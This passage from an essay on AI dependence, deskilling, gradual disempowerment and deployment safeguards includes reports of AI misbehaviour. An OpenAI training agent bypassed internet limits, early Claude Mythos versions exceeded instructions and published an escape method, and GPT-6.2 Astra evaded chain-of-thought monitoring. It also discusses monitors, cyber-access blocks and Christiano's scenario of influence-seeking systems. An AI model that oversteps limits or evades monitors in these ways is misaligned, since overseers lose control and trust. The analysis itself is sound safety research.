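Reliance could still grow, as one of Oberman's illustrations suggests. A driver stops checking her assistant because it is usually right, and a year later she cannot reconstruct the route by herself. To represent her, the model would also need a positive h for good answers. The equation would then produce the same growth, even though neither the system nor its operator was trying to cause it.

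### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

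The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, but not statistically significantly so.

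Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software's help become less focused and less motivated without it. But the study's comparison of the two periods was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, not because of AI.

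Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is a different measure from the one in the Polish study.

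| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a clinic that can phase a system out over months than for one whose system fails overnight.

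The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The results are also statistically compatible with a fall in their unaided detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden some loss, and two of them performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last period.

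Other evidence on doctors is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with the software improved doctors' later results, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

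Together, these results suggest that this kind of tool is unlikely to cause a large and permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors. But the tool only marks spots on a screen, and the doctors kept performing the examinations themselves. A superintelligent system that took over the whole procedure would leave them with no practice, which the colonoscopy studies did not test.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

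Beginners face a different risk, because AI may do the work they would have learned from. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some with only their books and notes.

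The ordinary chatbot raised the pupils' practice scores by 48 per cent, but they then scored 17 per cent lower than the control group in an exam without it. The hint-giving version, which used the same underlying model, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

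Both experiments were randomised, so they are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But they measured learning soon after the work. A programmer who scored badly on the quiz might have caught up after a month of using the library.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across controlled studies, in which AI often improves performance immediately but leaves people's later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, depending on how they use it. According to the paper, this does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning but are small, and companies' usage data, though they cover millions of people, mostly record the use of existing skills.

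Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even though only one of them could do it alone, and an employer who sees only the finished work cannot tell them apart. Tests without AI can help to show the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce any restriction on AI, and compared their records there with the entry lists of two supervised international contests that prohibit it. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement.

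### Emotional attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

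People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, so the study does not show that longer use caused the loneliness. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

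The randomised comparisons are more reliable, but still imperfect. Among people who talked for equally long, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, and this advantage disappeared with heavy use. However, comparing people at equal times partly undoes the random assignment, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice.

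Among heavy users, practical conversations about non-personal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations about freely chosen topics. People may therefore become attached even if they avoid companion apps.

On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Since every participant had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues cannot tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and emotional dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every day over several years.

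### When an institution cannot switch off

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget it. Suppose 8 per cent of a hospital's staff leave each year, and their replacements train only with its AI system. After ten years, only about 43 per cent of the staff will have worked there without it, and after twenty years about 19 per cent. Studies of whether experienced doctors forget their skills would not detect this change.

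The less experienced doctors in Norway gained most from the software, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising its use among trainees and early-career doctors. This makes sense for the patients those doctors treat now. But if a more powerful system did most of the work, the same policy would take practice away from the doctors who need it most.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that essential institutions may fail together when they depend on the same models or infrastructure. If ten hospitals in a region use ten different systems, each of which fails independently on one day in a hundred, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use one system that fails equally often, the chance is one in a hundred. Each hospital has the same number of bad days in both cases, but when a shared system fails, patients cannot go to a neighbouring hospital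 instead.

A patient gains little from a second opinion if both doctors rely on the same model, because both are likely to repeat its errors.

Dependence also gives the supplier power over its customers. Oberman compares building reliance to a pattern economists have studied, where firms in markets that are costly to leave charge little at first to win customers and more once they have them. Suppose a rival offers a hospital an equally good system for £2 million a year, but switching would cost £10 million in retraining, moving records and lost work. Over five years, the hospital saves money by staying if its current supplier charges less than £4 million a year. The supplier can therefore charge almost twice the rival's price without deceiving the hospital.

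Above all, dependence makes it harder to act on a suspicion. Suppose a hospital's staff think the system may have a fault that would kill 50 patients, but switching it off would cause delays that kill two. Switching it off saves lives on average only if the chance of a fault is above 2 in 50, or 4 per cent. With trained staff and backup procedures, switching off might cause only 0.1 deaths on average, and the hospital should then act once the chance exceeds 0.2 per cent. The dependent hospital therefore needs a probability twenty times as high to justify switching off.

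This calculation holds even if the staff are careful and the system does not resist being switched off. The problem would probably be worse with a superintelligent system, because the hospital would lose more by stopping it and staff would find it harder to tell whether an unusual decision was a fault or an improvement they did not understand.

### Dependence on good technology is normal

One reply is that people already depend on many things they could not replace. A city that lost electricity would soon be in serious trouble, but nobody concludes that cities should have done without it. Few people could grow enough food to live on, and most are much better off for not having to.

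AI also lets people do things they could never do alone. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from one company, but it would be strange to count all such reliance as harm, since developers cannot lose skills they never had.

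Dependence alone is no reason to reject a technology, but it becomes dangerous when a failure would do severe damage and people have no substitute they could use in time. The danger is greater if they cannot tell that something has gone wrong, or cannot refuse when a supplier changes the terms.

People can rely on electricity fairly safely. They notice a power cut at once, hospitals have generators, one power station can replace another, and regulators in many countries limit what suppliers may charge. By contrast, a hospital's AI system could give subtly wrong advice for months before anyone noticed, and a developer who used AI to do unfamiliar work may be unable to check the result. Choudhuri observes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

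A superintelligence that hardly ever fails could still cause more harm than a less reliable system if each failure does much more damage. If outages fall from ten days a year to one, but each day does twenty times as much harm because nobody remembers the old procedures, the yearly harm doubles. Reliability also gives managers a reason to stop paying for a fallback they never use.

An intent-aligned system could make dependence less likely. If a hospital wanted to remain able to work without it, the system could train new doctors, keep records in a form that a rival's system could read, and warn managers when too few staff could take over its work. Much depends on whether the hospital is willing to pay for this.

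A hospital that worked without its system for one day a month would give up about 3 per cent of the benefit and would learn how badly a real failure would affect it. But these days may not be enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the software caused the decline, hospitals also need to measure how well their staff work on the days without the system.

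## How ordinary decisions can add up to a loss of human influence

A hospital that works without its AI system one day a month, to keep its staff in practice, has higher costs than a rival that never does. If insurers send patients to the cheaper hospital, the first will come under pressure to drop its practice days, even though nobody means any harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decisions like this, repeated across a society, could cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Unlike a coup, this loss of influence doesn't require anyone to plan it, and it could happen while every AI system involved does what its operator asked.

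### The argument and its premises

In outline, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI can do so much of this work that they will need people far less.
3. Each replacement is reasonable for whoever makes it, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't.
4. When people lose influence in one domain, they find it harder to resist in the others.
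5. Past some point, people can no longer reverse the process.
6. So people may permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system seeks power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because an employer who needs staff has to pay them and a government that needs soldiers cannot treat soldiers' families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

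In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. If AI did that work instead, companies would have less reason to make what people want, unless people had another source of income.

Ideas and customs have so far needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going with few human followers. A minor precedent is "Sydney", a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in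 other companies' models.

Earlier machines replaced workers but left people the harder parts of the job. A calculator does arithmetic, but its user still has to know what to calculate, and AI may eventually do both. People may also stop acquiring skills before AI can fully replace them. A student who expects machines to do all translation by the time she graduates has little reason to study it, and agencies have little reason to train her.

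Influence also carries over from one domain to another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and a company that profits from automation could do the same to prevent limits on it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that analysts often neglect such indirect effects of AI, for example the political instability that could follow mass unemployment.

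People could lose economic influence even as they grow richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of income falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Their income rises by two-thirds, but their spending guides only a tenth of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

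### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. It spends £2 billion on technical colleges, which increase this revenue by 5 per cent. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises the same total mainly by taxing AI companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work | £80 billion | £10 billion |
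| Revenue from AI companies and other sources | £20 billion | £90 billion |
| Extra revenue from the colleges, minus their cost | £2 billion gain | £1.5 billion loss |
| Work-based revenue lost in a one-month general strike | £6.7 billion | £0.8 billion |

At first, even a government that cared only about money would keep the colleges open. Later, they stay open only if voters insist or ministers think it right. Workers can also no longer exert much pressure by striking, while the companies that now pay most of the taxes can threaten to move abroad. No minister has to plan any of this, since each year's budget may be a sensible response to the figures.

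The government could tax the companies and pay every citizen an allowance. This would solve the income problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The allowance protects people only while the state remains responsive to them, and the state has its own reasons to replace officials, police and soldiers with AI.

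The nearest real cases are rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can be less responsive to citizens, partly because they can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026) draws the same parallel and recommends that governments pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to. The tax could fund support for people who lose their jobs, but by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning it would also make the state less dependent on its citizens' work.

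Norway is good evidence that resource income alone need not ruin a democracy, since it has large oil revenues and its government is still responsive. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so institutions that people build early may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its companies, ministries and army, so it is much weaker evidence about a state that could do without its people's work altogether.

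### What Christiano and Critch had argued earlier

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a gradual loss of control. He argued that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. If a police force trains a system to reduce reported crimes, for example, the system may do it by discouraging people from reporting them. If companies, investors and legislators all use such systems, society will increasingly pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence. They would behave well while this was useful to them and stop during a crisis, when people could no longer recover.

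He presented both as problems that arise if people fail to solve intent alignment, so they do not directly refute the hopeful argument if it assumes that the systems are intent-aligned.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasized competition more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles and market structure, such as monopolies and unions, explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms.

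In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they can run without people. Because they also sell people cheap goods, nobody can make a good legal case against them. Eventually they use up things that people need to survive, such as drinking water. Critch also tells two variations, one in which engineers are replaced before managers and one in which banks automate instead of being left behind, and both end the same way. The stories illustrate the idea well, but Critch chose the endings, so their similarity is not evidence that real economies would behave this way.

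| Account | Why people lose influence | Does it need misaligned AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for people's goals, or seeks influence for itself | Yes |
| Critch | Competition favours organisations that take people out of decisions | Not at first, since each system can satisfy its immediate users, though the automated economy as a whole ends up working against people |
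| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people's work and consent | No |

Kulveit and colleagues also treat culture and the state as fully as the economy, which the other two accounts do not. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. That figure is one researcher's judgement and does not come from a model or data.

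### Whether loyal assistants would help

Critch argues that giving everyone an intent-aligned assistant would not guarantee that people keep their influence. He thinks such assistants would make each person more effective without making society healthier, and could even speed up a destructive process.

Suppose 100 fishing crews share a lake that can sustain a catch of 1,000 tonnes a year, and each takes 10 tonnes. Loyal assistants then help each crew catch 12, so the total rises to 1,200 tonnes and the stock begins to shrink. If one crew alone goes back to 10 tonnes, it gives up a sixth of its catch but reduces the total by less than 0.2 per cent. Its assistant can explain all this truthfully and still advise the crew to keep catching 12 tonnes.

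So loyal systems might well warn their users, but each user would still gain just as much by going along. The people who most need the warning may be outsiders, like the villagers downstream of the water company. Critch therefore wants developers to build systems that fit into society as well as serve their users, with workings that outsiders can inspect and recognise as fair.

One reply is that the crews on the lake would all be better off with an enforced limit, and loyal assistants could help them negotiate one, monitor catches and detect cheats. Christiano was more optimistic than Critch that people would reach such bargains. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent ordinary people's interests while keeping up with faster competitors. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve people's ability to cooperate as quickly as it improves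 their ability to compete, and nobody has good evidence on this yet.

### Whether institutions serve people only because they need them

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and people too ill to work, even though most of these people will never repay the money in taxes. Voters demand this spending, and many people think it is right. A defender of the hopeful argument can infer that votes and moral concern would still protect everyone after AI took over most jobs.

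But pensioners live in societies where other people still work, vote, serve in the police and care about their parents. Nobody has observed a modern state that needed almost none of its citizens, so the evidence cannot show how much votes and moral concern would achieve by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' premise is plausible because it is only that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Their conclusion also requires the remaining protections to fail.

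### Whether owners and voters keep legal control

People could stop working and still own the companies. If the systems are intent-aligned, they will serve the shareholders, who can tell them to spend the profits on whatever people need. The AI advisers in *What failure looks like* that deceive investors about what their money achieves would not be intent-aligned.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that ownership did not preserve power in the past. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that owners of old assets can fall behind when new assets grow faster, though aristocrats who invested in railways or mines could share in the growth.

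In his exchange with Critch, Christiano argued that people who spend some of their income on themselves would fall behind only slowly. Suppose one group reinvests 99 per cent of its income and another 95 per cent, and both earn the same return. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the second group's has grown about 6,900-fold, so the second group has lost less than a third of its position relative to the first. Critch replied that companies that ignore human values might earn better returns, because they could be faster and strike deals with each other more easily. Christiano saw no clear reason for such an advantage.

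The calculation helps only people who own something to reinvest. A worker with no savings loses her wages and has no dividends to replace them, so she depends on what voters can make the state do. Voters could tax the owners or give every citizen shares. That would work as long as officials carry out the law and courts enforce it, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while losing their effect. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. If the systems were loyal to the ministers, the ministers would still be in charge, but citizens could find it much harder to understand and challenge the ministers' actions.

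Intent alignment therefore helps owners and officials much more than it helps everyone else. It makes it less likely that nobody will be in control, but control could still rest with a small number of people.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens people. He says these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

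He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has strong worker protections, the Chinese Communist Party controls deployment tightly, and the United States regulates AI lightly, so people in these places may follow very different paths. Finally, predicting a loss of control could help prevent it. If enough people come to expect one, their fear may change politics before the technology arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls a social singularity.

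The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation. They argue that a state with automated surveillance and police could predict unrest and stop it early. They do not explain when resistance would succeed before a state had such tools. Their premises give the direction of each effect but not its size, and the size can decide the outcome. For example, if organisations hand over 10 per cent of the remaining human decisions to AI each year and people win back 2 per cent of the delegated ones, the share of decisions delegated to AI levels off at about 83 per cent. If people win back 10 per cent, it levels off at half.

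*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to specify the mechanism more precisely. In this account, visible crises draw money and experts away from long-term planning, governments lose the ability to judge what AI systems recommend, and the systems continue to apply outdated values. In simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These results depend on the rates assumed in the model, so they show that the proposed mechanism can be made consistent but are not a forecast.

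Jedlička's historical cases are also compatible with the pessimistic view. The Luddites did not stop mechanisation. British workers later gained unions and the vote while factories and armies still needed large numbers of them, a need that AI might remove. Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. His critique is a good reason to reject a smooth loss of human influence as the default forecast, but it does not show that conflict would restore that influence.

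### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

Some economists and political scientists expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies. Slow adoption gives voters, courts and unions time to see what goes wrong, and lets countries learn from one another. But gradual change can be hard to notice, because each year looks much like the last. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so nobody has the job of checking how much control people have left overall.

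A country that notices the problem may still hesitate to act alone. If it limits AI and its neighbours do not, the most powerful economies could become those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. The more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it.

The hardest premise to support is that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence need not lead to permanent disempowerment, since people may still be able to recover their influence. Past regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they could not function without people. Automation might remove that limit, but technical failures, foreign rivals or changes of mind among those still in charge could also reverse the loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*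 attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts, which fail for different reasons. Recovery is therefore much more likely if some countries keep institutions that people can run themselves than if all countries rely on the same few systems.

### What people can measure now

Companies are adopting AI steadily. About 22 per cent of American firms use it, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would take nearly ten years to reach 80 per cent, though adoption rarely rises at a constant rate. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect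 on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

These surveys measure use, which is different from influence. A firm that drafts its emails with AI and a firm that lets AI choose its investments may both answer yes when asked whether they use AI.

Anthropic has measured delegation more directly. It reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. An AI developer is also likely to delegate far earlier than a hospital or a tax office.

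The labour evidence is clearest for young people. An August 2026 update by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This gap does not prove that AI caused it, since exposed industries may have cut hiring for other reasons. Even if AI did cause it, these workers can still vote and move to other jobs, and employers still need most of the workforce. But the gap fits Kulveit and colleagues' concern that companies will stop investing in people's skills, because beginners who are never hired cannot become experts.

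To track the loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws are for people to understand. They admit that researchers lack an independent standard for judging how well whole institutions serve people. A fall in workers' share of national income would also be hard to interpret, because it could accompany either generous dividends for everyone or a government that no longer responds to its citizens.

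Failed attempts to take decisions back would be stronger evidence of a serious loss of influence. Voters might, for example, elect a government that promised to return certain decisions to people, then find that it could not do so without closing hospitals or losing most of its revenue. The surveys of adoption and employment measure how much work people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back.

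## What people decide when they deploy a system

Voters can take decisions back from AI more easily if somebody has kept a way to switch the systems off. People largely decide whether to keep one when they deploy a system. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system's effects depend on what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its abilities.

Deployment involves at least seven decisions. The developer makes most of them, but an operator often chooses the tools and the supervision, and a government may have a say in who gets access.

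| Decision | What a cautious choice makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the system | Any harm from this system | The same harm from another developer's system |
| Whether staff may use it internally | Damage to the developer's own computers, and misuse by insiders | Harm after a later release |
| Who else gets access | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved users, and domination by the few who have access |
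| Which tools and permissions it has | Direct damage by the system | Harm through people who act on its answers |
| How much it does unsupervised | Mistakes that a person would notice | Mistakes that nobody would recognise |
| Who watches it | Repeated misuse and repeated accidents | A single irreversible act |
| Whether anyone can withdraw it | Harm that continues after people discover it | Harm already done, and harm from the withdrawal itself if people depend on the system |

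None of these decisions determines how much of a society's work AI does in total. A hospital, a bank and a ministry could each choose well on all seven and still contribute to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Training and internal use

A developer that decides not to train a system rules out harm from it but also gives up its benefits. It can instead train the system to be bad at particular tasks. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI removing violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator. This approach works best for narrow abilities. A superintelligence that knew ordinary chemistry could probably work out much of what its developer had left out about poisons.

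Pausing training can give safeguards time to catch up. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens when AI capabilities grow faster than that capacity. Nobody has a unit for either, and the gap may already be unsafe before it widens, or still be safe afterwards if the safeguards had a margin to begin with.

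A system can affect outsiders even during training. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a limit on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

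A developer's staff are usually the first people to use a new system. In February 2026, Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before most staff could use it, the first time it had held such a review. The model passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

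The review missed important problems. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it stopped similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, another version escaped from a restricted computer as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests cannot easily imitate the long working sessions on networked computers where this kind of behaviour occurs.

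Anthropic considers the final version its best-aligned model up to that point, but also thinks it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but gets hired for harder climbs. Suppose a new model makes serious mistakes half as often per task, and staff respond by giving it four times as many tasks. The number of serious mistakes then doubles, and each may do more damage if staff have also given the model wider permissions. Better alignment can therefore leave people less safe if it leads them to relax other limits on how the model is used.

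### Access, permissions and supervision

A developer can offer the same model on different terms to different people. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why Anthropic does this for security work. The skills that help a team find and repair a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so the models that anyone can use block most of this work. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Under Defence Access, they can do work such as investigating break-ins, and Red Team Access also allows simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test.

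Anthropic tested the restrictions by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each, under different terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defence Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
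| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards. A third level, Specialised Access, effectively offers the model on those terms to a few organisations that test systems such as power grids.

The test is unusually clear evidence that a deployment decision matters, because the model was the same each time. But Anthropic ran it, and it measures how well the blocks work, not how well the company chooses whom to approve. An approved employee could attack a rival, or a thief could take over the employee's account.

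Restrictions also obstruct honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and warn that limiting what an AI system can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think such limits are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. The potential harm from a superintelligence would easily be high enough, but a targeted restriction would be harder to find because almost all of its abilities would have both good and bad uses.

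Permissions limit what the system can do directly. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices could let it only read them, prepare payments for a clerk to approve, or send the money itself. If the agent can only prepare payments, a wrong one goes through only if the clerk also misses the error. Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to use it in settings where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

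Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions protects people only if the reviewer has time to think about them. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each will need more than eight hours to review them. If she checks a random 5 per cent, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing any particular bad action. Developers therefore leave much of the monitoring to other software. Before OpenAI expanded its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

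Such monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra does. Monitors that also saw the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A monitor might not understand the purpose of a superintelligence's actions even if it saw all of them.

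### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close an account, add a filter overnight or end the service. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file at almost no cost and run the model elsewhere. Anderljung and Hazell expect users with full access to be able to disable most safeguards. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

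Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer discovers a danger and asks them to delete it. Even if each has a 99.9 per cent chance of complying, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. One remaining copy is enough to produce more. A court could order deletion but could hardly verify it, and if the developer released a safer version, people who preferred the old one could keep using it.

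The harm need not be permanent. Defences improve, and a very large model needs expensive hardware that few people own. But a mistaken release costs more than a mistaken delay, because the developer can still publish the weights later. The following example uses invented numbers:

- Publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years.
- There is a 10 per cent chance that, in the first year, people find a use for the model that does 100 of harm a year for as long as they have it.
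- If the developer publishes at once, the average result is 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.
- If it runs the model itself for a year, at half the benefit, and publishes only if no such use appears, the average result is 5 − 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 76.

The second policy does better even though a dangerous use would do its full harm in the trial year. This result depends on the trial being long enough for the dangerous use to appear. If it appeared only in the third year, the delay would lose a benefit of 5 without preventing any harm.

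Developers also have good reasons to publish weights. Independent researchers can examine the model, and no small group has sole control of it. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the supplier triples the price or cuts off access. No one can recall published weights, which makes misuse harder to stop but also protects people who depend on the system.

Access to a hosted model is easier to withdraw, but users keep the answers they have already received, and competitors may have trained their own models on those answers. OpenAI has tried to prevent this practice, called distillation, with GPT-6.2.

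### Systems that only answer or predict

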